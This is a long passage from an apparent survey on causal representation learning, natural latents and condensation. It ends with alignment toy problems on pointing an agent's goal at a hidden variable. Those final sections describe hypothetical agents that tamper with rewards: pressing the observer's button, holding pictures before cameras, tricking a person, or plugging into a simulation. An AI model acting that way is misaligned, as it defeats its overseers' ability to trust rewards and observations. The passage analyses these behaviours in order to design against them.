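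Another effect of the temperature could rule out D as a replacement for T. Suppose the apricot gives off a scent that depends on its temperature but not directly on the lamp. If D replaced T, the scent would depend on D + 0.25L, so the network would need an arrow from the lamp to the scent that it doesn't need with T.

### What the theorems require

Researchers have proved versions of this result for many kinds of network and mixing function. The table compares theorems by Brehmer and colleagues (2022), Squires and colleagues (2023), von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), and Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), along with BISCUIT, a method by Lippe and colleagues (2023). It also includes theorems from *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026). A "nonparametric" theorem doesn't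 assume a particular formula for the functions, but they must still be smooth, and the mixing function must be invertible.

| Result | Network and mixing function | Interventions | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Both linear | One perfect intervention on each hidden variable | Order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Both nonparametric | Two different perfect interventions on each variable, grouped by target | Order and an invertible change of scale |
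| Brehmer and colleagues | Both nonparametric | Paired readings from before and after perfect interventions, covering every variable | Order and an invertible change of scale |
| BISCUIT | Both nonparametric, with causes acting only from one time step to the next | Recorded actions that switch variables between two mechanisms | Order and an invertible change of scale |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Both linear | Soft interventions, possibly on several variables at once | Each variable may be mixed with some of its parents |
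| Ng and colleagues | Network with additive Gaussian noise, nonparametric mixing | Soft interventions, possibly on several variables at once | Each variable may be mixed with some of its parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Both linear | A few interventions, each on several variables | Order and scale |

The number of interventions needed can be a serious obstacle. Lee and colleagues, citing Squires and colleagues, note that if each intervention affects one variable, the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of hidden variables. The linear result also requires perfect interventions. According to Ng and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, with one soft intervention per variable, a recovered variable may be mixed with any of its ancestors, and the agent learns which variables affect which but not which effects are direct.

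The subtraction above explains why von Kügelgen and colleagues ask for two perfect interventions on each variable. Comparing one intervention with the undisturbed condition leaves a term that involves the target's parents, but two perfect interventions on the same target both remove the parents' influence, so the difference between them depends on the target alone. With only two hidden variables, one intervention on each is enough if the mechanisms are free of certain coincidences.

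For more than two variables, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which interventions share a target, but not which variable each intervention affects. Ng and colleagues prove that when each intervention has a single target, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables. Somebody who sorts recordings into "the hotplate at its first setting" and "the hotplate at its second setting" has already supplied the knowledge that these two interventions share a target.

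Brehmer and colleagues instead use pairs of readings that show the same situation with and without an intervention. Everything the intervention doesn't affect stays the same, including chance influences. If the hotplate comes on and the apricot's position is unchanged in every pair, a variable that blends position with temperature is easy to reject. A robot could approximate such pairs by taking one picture just before it acts and another just after, if nothing else moves in between.

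BISCUIT fits a robot more directly because it uses the robot's own record of its actions. It assumes that each hidden variable has one mechanism when the robot is interacting with it and another when it isn't. The robot doesn't need to know which actions affect which variables, but no two variables can always switch mechanisms together. If the robot's only way to warm an apricot also lights it up, its actions don't give it separate evidence about the apricot's temperature and lighting.

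Real changes are often soft and affect several things at once. Jin and Syrgkanis characterise the ambiguity that soft interventions leave, which the fan illustrates. A variable may stay mixed with its "surrounding parents", the parents that also directly cause all of its children. The lamp is a surrounding parent of the temperature if the temperature has no children, but not if the temperature affects a scent that the lamp doesn't affect directly.

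Ng and colleagues extend this guarantee to nonparametric mixing, with unknown targets, and recover the whole causal graph among the hidden variables. Their method depends on a property of additive Gaussian noise. A variable with no children appears in log p(z) only through a term of the form

−(zᵢ − f(parents))² / 2σ².

The second derivative of this term with respect to zᵢ is constant, so differentiating it again with respect to any variable gives zero. This lets the method find a variable at the bottom of the graph and then its parents. It then sets that variable aside and repeats this with the rest.

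The theorem requires the derivatives to vary independently across the conditions. Counting the quantities in this requirement gives at least eight conditions for two hidden variables joined by an arrow, and at least 16 for three variables with an arrow between every pair. The linear lamp would fail the requirement however many conditions the agent saw, because all its third derivatives are zero.

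With linear mixing, Lee and colleagues need far fewer interventions. Each intervention can hold many variables constant at once, and the agent need not know which ones. For any two hidden variables, some intervention must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six interventions are enough for 20 variables if each variable is a target in a different set of three interventions. The number of interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, which is the best possible rate even for an agent that can observe all the variables directly and knows the targets.

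Their method compares the spaces that the readings fill. With three hidden variables, the readings occupy three dimensions no matter how many pixels there are. Holding one variable constant flattens them into a plane. If one intervention fixes the first variable and another fixes the second, the two planes meet in a line, which shows how the third variable affects the pixels. The theorem also requires data with two levels of noise in each hidden variable, and the ratio between the levels must be different for each variable.

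Most earlier theorems describe what an agent could learn from unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also give finite-sample guarantees for the graph, the mixing function and the intervention targets. They know of only one earlier error bound, which covers interventions on single variables and requires 16 times as much data to halve the guaranteed error. Both results assume that the camera adds no noise. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows noisy readings, but its method has to be given the causal graph and the intervention targets.

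### A test with real light

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, several light sensors, and two polarising filters that can rotate. The five hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set these themselves, so they could compare whatever a method recovered with the true values.

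Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the camera is overexposed, and the amount of light passing through the filters varies with the square of the cosine of the angle between them. Reflections from the filter frames reveal each filter's angle. A network trained on images labeled with the true inputs reliably recovered all five inputs from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

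Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each from a different family. They ran each on the real data and on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

Contrastive CRL, which Buchholz and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one intervention on each hidden variable. It received 10,000 images from each of six conditions. Its score for recovering the variables, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. The five variables form ten pairs, and the number of errors in the recovered causal graph rose from 2 on the simulated images to an average of 7.6 on the real ones. Five runs on the real data gave very different graphs.

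The method assumes that a hidden state always produces the same image. In the tunnel it doesn't, because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. The strength of this noise also depends on the filter angles, so even a model that adds noise of constant strength would be wrong. Since the method did well on the simulator, the noise is the most likely reason for its failure.

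The multiview method (Yao et al., 2024) is designed to find what different sets of sensors have in common. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the sensors near the lamp, even though different colours can produce similar readings in those sensors, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and a sensor that measures the angle almost directly, a task that seems easier. The image-processing part of the model had not learned the angles, although a network with the same architecture could learn them from labelled examples.

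CITRIS, a 2022 method from Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences of images and receives a label at each step for the input the experimenters changed. Ideally, each recovered variable predicts its own input with a score of 1 and every other input with a score of 0. When Gamella and colleagues tested the method, the average score for the right input was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the highest scores for wrong inputs averaged 0.62 and 0.64. Camera noise can't be the main problem, because the method did almost as badly on the simulated data, which has none. However, Gamella and colleagues left out a step that the original study used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true values.

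The experimenters reproduced results from the original papers to check their code, consulted the researchers behind two of the methods, and tried many settings. They still couldn't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS work. The theorems apply to a learner that has unlimited data and finds the best possible fit, so these failures don't refute them. But the failures are strong evidence that an agent couldn't rely on these implementations in a kitchen, where the optics are much worse. The tunnel experiments also tested only half of the problem, because the mixing function was real but a computer generated the inputs from an artificial causal model.

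### Who has to intervene

To use these theorems, an agent needs data in which the hidden variables change in sufficiently different ways. A robot can move an apricot or switch on a lamp, but it can't vary the season or the mood of the person watching the plate. The changes can also come from a designer or happen by themselves, and they may be gradual, as when a lamp warms up. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) describes a method that tracks gradual changes as mixtures of a few basic mechanisms, but training it requires labelled data from each mechanism on its own.

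If the passive training phase in Arbital's proposal consists only of watching an undisturbed scene, the negative results apply to a camera with an unknown mixing function. But designers could intervene in the scene while the agent watches, and for most of these theorems the agent would only need to know which recordings came from which condition.

The interventions must not change the mixing function g. If a robot's arm shakes the camera whenever it moves the apricot, g changes too, and its contribution no longer cancels. The agent would then attribute some effects of the camera's motion to the hidden variables.

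Most of the theorems also assume that the hidden variables are continuous, like temperature. Whether an apricot is present is a binary variable, so these theorems don't cover it, and the discrete models of the previous section fit it better.

Invertibility is the hardest condition to meet in Yudkowsky's example, because it requires different hidden states to produce different readings. If a fake looks exactly like an apricot, the camera gives the same image for both, and no intervention on either would let the agent use images to tell them apart. A scale under the plate could make the combined camera and scale readings different. The designers would also have to vary the fakes separately from the apricots, because otherwise the agent might recover a single variable that covers both.

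## When two models contain the same hidden variable

The theorems in the last section compare the hidden variables a learner recovers with the true ones. Often we need to compare two models with each other instead. A person who asks for an apricot has a model of the world in which apricots cause some of what she sees, and the agent that receives the request has its own model. Both models may predict every observation correctly and still contain different hidden variables.

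Suppose a person believes the original probabilities for the apricot network, and an agent has learned the alternative set with the perfect scale. Both will predict the same frequency for every combination of readings, but the agent will use "apricot" to mean just a positive reading on the scale.

### Values that refer to a model

This mismatch matters most when somebody's goals depend on the hidden variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) represents a person as a textbook causal reasoner who has an acyclic causal graph and a utility function over its variables, and who chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables are hidden. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound.

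The person's model can also be far too large to work through, because she fills in a part of it only when a decision requires it. This is how she can value the happiness of strangers she has never thought about. She wants the strangers to *be* happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. Her utility therefore depends on the actual values of hidden variables, including many she will never estimate.

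These variables are defined only inside her model. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an agent that wants to help her has nothing to make happy. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to speak of such values as satisfied in the real world. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables in hers, and what "correspond" means.

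The obvious ways around the problem fail. If an agent asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will give a low rank to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news. But they will miss killings that no picture shows, so the agent may learn that people prefer unreported killings. If the agent asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model. Genetic engineering, for example, would not have fit a premodern thinker's model. Observing people's choices doesn't solve the problem either. Choices depend only on people's estimates of the hidden variables, and an agent can't learn from someone's choices how much she values the happiness of people those choices never affect.

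An agent that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly. If it keeps its own better model, that model may not contain the variables in her utility function. Still, Wentworth thinks some hidden variables correspond to something outside the model. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

### The natural latent theorem

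Everyday evidence also suggests that concepts converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could mean. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this observation in *Natural Latents* to motivate a mathematical question. Alice's model contains a hidden variable, and she knows only that Bob's model makes the same predictions as hers. Under what conditions can she be sure that his model contains the same variable?

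They assume Alice and Bob divide some of what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each part can be large, such as everything visible in one half of a room. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but their hidden variables may differ. Two properties of a hidden variable then matter.

- It *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value.
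- It is *redundant* if X₁ alone determines its value, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no further information about a distant one.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable, and suppose Λ′ is either 0 or 1. We can read Λ′ off X₁ or off X₂, and the two answers always match. Fix a value of Λ, and let q be the probability that Λ′ is 1 given that value. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, the probability that both answers are 1 is q². But the answers always match, so this probability is also q. Therefore q² = q, so q is 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

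This guarantees that if Alice's variable is natural, it equals some function of the variables in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's hidden variables to explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so Bob's must mediate. Alice's natural variable is redundant, so Bob's variables determine it. If Bob's variable is also natural, each determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

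This condition cannot be weakened. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ is constant once he knows it and a constant is independent of everything. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. Like Bob, the agent with the perfect scale used one of the two readings as its hidden variable.

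The theorem shows that a translation exists, but it doesn't provide one. Alice and Bob would still have to find out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

Noisy observations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures errors in bits of entropy, the average amount of information needed to record a variable's value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mediation error ε₁ is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error ε₂ is the largest entropy that Λ′ can still have when we know only one of the two observations. Knowing Λ then leaves Λ′ with an entropy of at most

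ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches, and ε₁ is 0.

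The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch can be used to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only for biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the range. For those biases the uncertainty is roughly one bit, which comes to about 0.06 bits when averaged over all biases.

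The theorem therefore guarantees that the median has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of entropy left once the bias is known. Calculating the remaining entropy directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose by a factor of three. It is still informative, because the median has one bit of entropy when the bias is unknown.

The median is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. An agent that tracked only the median couldn't explain why, when one batch has 90% heads, the other has about 90% too. The bias, recorded to a suitable precision, comes much closer to having both properties.

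Grouping the flips is essential because a single flip provides very little information about the bias, and the error bound grows with the number of separate observations. For 1,000 rolls of an unfair die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as the other.

### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent between two observations exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent given that shared value. One reading from the camera and one from the scale don't meet this condition. All four combinations of readings occur, so the only functions that always match are constants, and conditioning on a constant doesn't remove the correlation between the readings.

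The presence of an apricot is not even a good approximate natural latent here. Its entropy is 0.88 bits before any reading. On average, 0.38 bits remain after the camera's report alone, and 0.34 after the scale's reading alone. The theorem's bound is about 0.75 bits, so it guarantees the person almost nothing about what the agent's hidden variable means.

Repeated readings can lower this bound. Suppose the apricot stays where it is while each sensor takes ten readings with independent errors. Either sensor's readings then leave less than 0.001 bits of doubt about the apricot, and the bound falls below 0.002 bits. But if any picture in front of the camera stays there the whole time, the camera leaves about 0.26 bits of doubt however long the agent watches.

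If the ghosts' happiness affects nothing that anybody observes, no observation determines it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model contains it. The theorem also may not cover some of Wentworth's more ordinary examples. A person cares whether a stranger's smile is sincere, but the stranger's feelings may leave few traces, and perhaps no two separate observations both reveal them. Natural latents solve the pointers problem only for things that leave clear evidence in several places, and people care about many other things.

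### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable for a whole collection of observations, but most scenes have many hidden causes, each affecting only some of the observations. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) labels each hidden variable with the set of observations it contributes to. For three observations, there can be one variable that contributes to all three, one for each pair, and one for each single observation. Many of these can be empty. The only requirement is that each observation can be reconstructed from the variables that contribute to it.

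In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Demski (2025) compares the hidden variables to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks small whatever the visitors ask.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen, each either cat or dog if the topic is animals, or hammer or saw if it is tools. This takes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table gives the number of bits a reader has to fetch under three ways of storing them.

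| Question about | Fewest bits possible | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If the words are filed separately, a reader who asks about two of them has to retrieve the topic twice. Only filing the topic under everything it affects keeps retrieval to the minimum for every question.

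The general measure is the *conditioned score*. Let Y_A be the hidden variable that contributes to the set of observations A, and let B be the set that somebody asks about. Then

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C whose set C contains A and more),

where H is entropy and the sum covers every A that shares at least one observation with B. The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches Y_A also fetches everything filed under a larger set that contains A, and can use it to interpret Y_A. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the observations in B. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every B.

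A less artificial case has 36 points on a plane, always in four clusters that form two groups. The clusters in a group lie close together, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals. One could describe each point in terms of all the earlier ones, but answering a question about the last point would then require the whole description. If a single hidden variable generated all 36 points, answering a question about any point would require the whole description.

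A hierarchy does much better. It stores the shape under all the points, each group's centre under that group, each cluster's centre under that cluster, and the remaining scatter under single points. The score is slightly above the minimum for most questions, because to answer a question about one point, a reader has to fetch the exact centre of its cluster, which can't be worked out from the point alone. Condensation works well when a few observations are enough to determine the hidden variables behind them.

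The score can be perfect only if each hidden variable is a function of any one of the observations it contributes to. The hidden variables must also form a Bayesian network in which the parents of Y_A are the variables indexed by larger sets that contain A.

As Demski's review notes, some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third observation records whether the coins match. Any two of the three observations are independent, so only a constant can be computed from each of them alone. A perfect condensation would therefore have no variable, except constants, shared by more than one observation, and the three observations would have to be independent. They aren't, because any two determine the third.

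### How closely two condensations agree

If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their hidden variables match in a cumulative sense. In each agent's model, Y_A and the hidden variables for all larger sets containing A together determine the corresponding collection in the other agent's model.

The individual variables need not match. In Kirchner's example, one agent might record the topic and whether each word is in the set {*cat*, *hammer*}, while another might record the topic and whether each word is in the set {*cat*, *saw*}. Neither yes-or-no variable determines the other, but either one, together with the topic, determines the word.

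We can build a condensation from a natural latent, and vice versa. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, we assign it to the set of all observations, assign each raw observation to the set containing only itself, and leave every other set empty. If the natural latent's two errors are each at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum. When we apply this construction to two exact natural latents, the result that they determine each other becomes a special case of the agreement between perfect condensations.

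In the other direction, we can choose some of the observations in a condensation and bundle together every hidden variable that contributes to more than one of them. This bundle mediates between the chosen observations, at least approximately, but recovering it may take all but one of them, so in general it is only a *weak* natural latent. For the 36 points, the bundle includes the four cluster centres, and no single point reveals all of them. The bundle is a full natural latent when nearly everything the chosen observations share comes from variables that contribute to all of them, as with points from the same cluster.

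Perfect condensations are rare, so the results for imperfect ones matter more. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) calls a condensation "almost perfect" if it doesn't have too many hidden variables, the variables nearly satisfy the independences of the hierarchy, and an agent can nearly recover each variable from any large enough group of the observations it contributes to. Eisenstat's example is a bag of unfair dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls from two of them. An agent can learn little about either die from one sum, but it can infer the bias of each die from many sums. A low conditioned score guarantees the recovery and independence conditions, but it doesn't limit the number of hidden variables.

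The variables in two almost perfect condensations match one for one if the sets of observations that the variables contribute to differ enough. If the sets don't differ enough, an agent can still work out each variable in one model from a small number of variables in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without stating or proving them as theorems, and says he would like less artificial examples to which they apply.

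The separation fails in ordinary scenes. For example, a hidden variable for a tree's position and one for the shape of a large branch affect many of the same points in an image. If an agent can't locate the tree without looking at the branch, it may be unable to separate the two variables cleanly.

Two models of the same random walk can have no hidden variables in common. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random every second. One agent summarises the path by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another agent does the same but divides the path at slightly different times. Both hierarchies satisfy the independence condition exactly, but their variables don't match one to one. A few positions in one model determine each position in the other only approximately, though the two agents could still understand each other well.

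### Objections to condensation

In a review, Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but raises two objections to it as a model of thinking. First, the theory counts the resources used to fetch information but ignores those used to compute with it. Second, its results depend on the assumption that people ask several questions at once, which seems artificial. If questions came one at a time, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to each, and there would be no reason to form shared concepts. Demski suggests that counting the resources used for storage as well as retrieval might restore a reason to form them.

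A commenter on the review wondered whether one notebook per question might be the best arrangement, which would make condensation a poor theory of hidden variables. Demski replied that the best arrangement usually recovers the variables a person would want to write down. The table above supports this, since filing the words separately takes an extra bit for every pair.

Another reader was sceptical that such a theory could make AI systems easier to interpret, because different systems may not organise information in the same way. Demski answered that Eisenstat's theorem is some evidence that they do, since it proves agreement under stated conditions. The reader then objected that such mathematical theories often rest on questionable assumptions that make their theorems easy to misread. This objection seems fair here, because the theorem's relevance to real systems depends on how often its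 conditions hold.

As a first step, Kirchner calculated scores for features extracted from small language models. In artificial data with seven shared yes-or-no variables, features from a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, came 86% of the way to the best possible score. Features from principal component analysis, an older method, did much worse. But they did better than the autoencoder's when the shared variable was a choice among 50 words, because the autoencoder used its few features for individual words. These results show that the score responds to real structure, but Kirchner did not test whether good representations agree with each other. One way to test this would be to train two autoencoders from different starting points and compare their features.

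According to Demski, Eisenstat objects that Wentworth's theory is too objective. It suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, while Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, because it also gives conditions under which one set of hidden variables is correct, up to relabelling.

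### What both theories take for granted

Both theories assume that the agents have already divided their observations in the same way. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes the strategy as assuming that agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and deriving agreement on more abstract ones. The agents need to agree that the shared variables exist, but they don't need to agree on every question about them.

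A hidden variable can disappear when the same data are divided into different observed variables. Suppose two accurate thermometers hang in the same room, with normally distributed errors of equal size, and the room's temperature is also normally distributed. The readings are strongly dependent because both reflect the temperature. Another agent that receives the sum and difference of the readings has the same information, but the sum and difference are independent, so there is no dependence for a hidden variable to explain. The agent could still estimate the temperature from the sum, but neither theory gives it a reason to treat the temperature as a hidden cause.

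How the text was divided also mattered in Kirchner's experiments. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. The observations were the words at fixed positions in each passage, and a random passage has little structure tied to position. Kirchner suggests that dividing the text by grammatical units might work better.

Even the size of each observation can matter. In a version of condensation that counts the symbols in written records, a single coin flip takes one symbol however biased the coin is, so recording the bias saves no symbols. Recording it helps only if each observation contains several flips. Demski considers this a blemish and suggests allowing symbols of different lengths, with shorter ones for more probable outcomes.

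Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the two observations in question, though Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else. Someone who believes in ghosts may expect noises at night that a sceptic doesn't, and the theorem can't connect their concepts through observations they predict differently.

Agreement also holds only for the distribution on which the agents agree. If two variables have always coincided in the agents' shared experience, as apricots and heavy orange objects might, they count as one variable under the theorem.

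Finally, both theories concern correlation rather than intervention. Wentworth and Lorell draw their conditions as Bayesian networks, but the arrows only describe how a distribution factorises. Alice may think a natural latent causes both X₁ and X₂, while Bob thinks X₁ causes the latent, which causes X₂. They then agree on every probability but disagree about what happens if somebody sets X₁ from outside, as with the reversed arrow in the apricot network.

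A natural latent may not be the cause that people care about. If two computers each keep an exact log of the camera's reports, the natural latent between the logs is the camera's report, because it can be read from either log and explains everything they have in common. Alice and Bob are certain to share this variable, but holding a picture of an apricot in front of the camera will usually set it to "apricot".

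## Directing an agent's goal at a hidden variable

An agent can have a variable that accurately tracks whether an apricot is present and still pursue something else, because its trainers can reward only what they observe. Arbital describes a toy problem that isolates this difficulty.

### The toy problem

Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment at each step. The intended goal is E₁, which equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a percept S, such as video, which depends on the hidden variables in a complicated way. It also receives a simple reward signal R, which depends on the hidden variables and on the agent's action A. The next state of the environment depends on the current state and the action.

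At first the designers restrict the agent's actions. If its output is a list of numbers, they might clip every number to at most 0.5. Under this restriction only E₁ to Eₘ vary. The other hidden variables stay at zero, and as long as they do, R equals E₁. The designers then widen the range of actions, which lets the agent change the other variables too. Some non-zero values of these variables produce a reward when there is no apricot, and this reward is easier to get than the one for apricots.

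Suppose a robot arm with a restricted reach puts an apricot on the plate in 60% of its attempts. With its full reach it could use a second bowl of fruit and succeed 90% of the time. It could also press the observer's button itself, which works 99% of the time.

| Agent | Reward rate, restricted reach | Reward rate, full reach | Apricots, full reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues R | 60% | 99% | 0% |
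| Stops learning after the restricted phase | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pursues E₁ | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Arbital predicts that ordinary training will produce an agent that pursues R. An agent that stops learning avoids the button, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a solution has to use the wider range of actions to obtain E₁ more effectively. All three agents earn the same reward during the restricted phase, so the trainers can't use reward to choose between them.

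At some point in training, the agent must also be able to interfere with its percepts. If one part of S matched E₁ whatever the agent did, an agent that pursued only that part of S would seem to have solved the problem. Outside the toy problem, a capable agent could put a screen in front of any camera, so the apparent solution would fail.

Arbital's causal approach, described in the first section, requires both identifying E₁ while the agent is passive and keeping the agent directed at E₁ once it can interfere.

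The methods in the earlier sections help with identification by recovering hidden variables, but they don't name them. R could supply the name, because it equals E₁ during the passive phase. But R also equals anything else that coincides with E₁ in that phase, such as the observer's belief that there is an apricot. Designers can rule out some of these alternatives, but only ones they have thought of, by staging cases for the agent to watch, such as holding up a picture and giving no reward. The earlier methods don't address the other requirement, because they produce a model rather than a goal.

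Yudkowsky's article on strawberries proposes a demonstration that would test both. The algorithm would need a causal model of its environment and the ability to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It would learn a goal concept and pursue it. It would also be able to fake strawberries or its own sensor readings, and would pass if it pursued real strawberries anyway. If the agent couldn't fake either one, it could pass even with a purely sensory goal.

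### Learning to avoid tampering

Arbital also describes a more direct approach, in which the designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions, each time creating a new and easier way to get R without changing E₁. In the early rounds, an extra signal Q indicates when the agent has obtained R by a fake method. The designers then change the algorithm and switch Q off. They hope that the agent has by then learned a general rule, either not to interfere with R or to pursue the E₁ that R indicates. Keeping Q on permanently would not solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with Q as well.

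Yudkowsky thought that researchers should try this, and that they probably could with the software of the time. But he considered it an ad hoc answer to a deep problem, because it might only train the agent to avoid one kind of interference that it causes itself. He was more hopeful that an agent directed at the identified cause would keep optimising for apricots if a stranger started interfering with the reward button.

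The apricot network illustrates his point. Suppose a stranger holds up a picture and the agent notices. An apricot then no longer affects how often the camera reports one, so an agent that pursues reports but has learned not to fake them gains nothing by fetching an apricot. An agent whose goal is E still has a reason to fetch one, because doing so raises the probability it assigns to there being an apricot from 0.30 to 1.

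### Utility over the states of a model

If the agent has the right network and the designers know which variable is E, the goal is easy to write down. The agent predicts how each action will affect E and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Placing an apricot scores 1, and holding up a picture scores 0.30.

The prediction has to concern E itself and not the agent's later belief about E. Suppose the agent will have only the camera as evidence and won't remember what it did. Its expected later belief that an apricot is there is then about 0.74 whether it places an apricot or holds up a picture. An agent that maximised this belief would have no reason to prefer placing the apricot.

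In two early designs, Dewey (2011) and Hibbard (2012) gave agents goals about the world without starting from a known network. As Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, both tried to extend AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI treats part of its input as the reward, whereas their agents learn a utility function over states of the world. Someone has to specify what a state of the world is, a prior over possible utility functions, and a model that relates utility functions to observations and changes of state. Everitt and Hutter (2016) made that model easier to specify by showing that, in some cases, an agent can use its reward as evidence about the utility function rather than as a direct measure of success.

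A causal network would settle what a state is, namely a value for every variable. It would not supply the prior. Suppose the agent starts with two equally probable utility functions, one worth 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and the other worth 1 when the camera reports one. If the camera was right every time during training, both explain the rewards equally well and remain equally probable. The expected utilities are then

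- placing an apricot: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975
- holding up a picture: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625

The uncertain agent prefers the apricot as long as fetching it costs less than 0.35 more than holding up the picture. An agent certain that the goal was apricots would accept an extra cost of up to 0.70. If the prior left out the utility function the designers intended, the agent could not learn it from any amount of reward.

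### Closeness to a known good state

Taylor and colleagues suggest a way to define a goal in a learned model without first finding the right variable. In their example, the designers want a sandwich in a room, and the system has a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses when there is food. Somebody puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers note which state, G, the system thinks the world is in. They then choose a feature map φ, which summarises each state s as a short list of numbers, and define

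U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖,

where the double bars mean distance. A state has high utility if its features are close to those of G, so φ determines which differences between states matter. Taylor and colleagues consider three states.

- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the same weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
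- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a simulation of a room with a sandwich.

All three can produce the same readings at that moment. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a state's features make *future* observations easy to predict. If the system moved the camera, it would still see a sandwich in state A but would see a sheet of paper in state B. Because the same action leads to different observations, a φ that is good for prediction will probably separate the two states, and U can then give the real sandwich a higher value.

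This doesn't separate the real sandwich from the simulation, because a good enough simulation responds to every action, including moving the camera, exactly as the real room would. States A and C then predict the same future, so φ can give them the same features.

Taylor and colleagues deal with the simulation by considering the state just before the system is fully inside it, when the system may still be able to leave and observe that there is no sandwich. The future predicted from that state differs from the one predicted from state A, so the earlier state's features are probably far from A's. If φ can change only a little from one step to the next, the features of state C must be close to those of the earlier state, and therefore far from A's. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and features can move at most 1 unit per step, C is at least 9 units from A. Features with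 this restriction are called slow, and other researchers had already found them useful in reinforcement learning.

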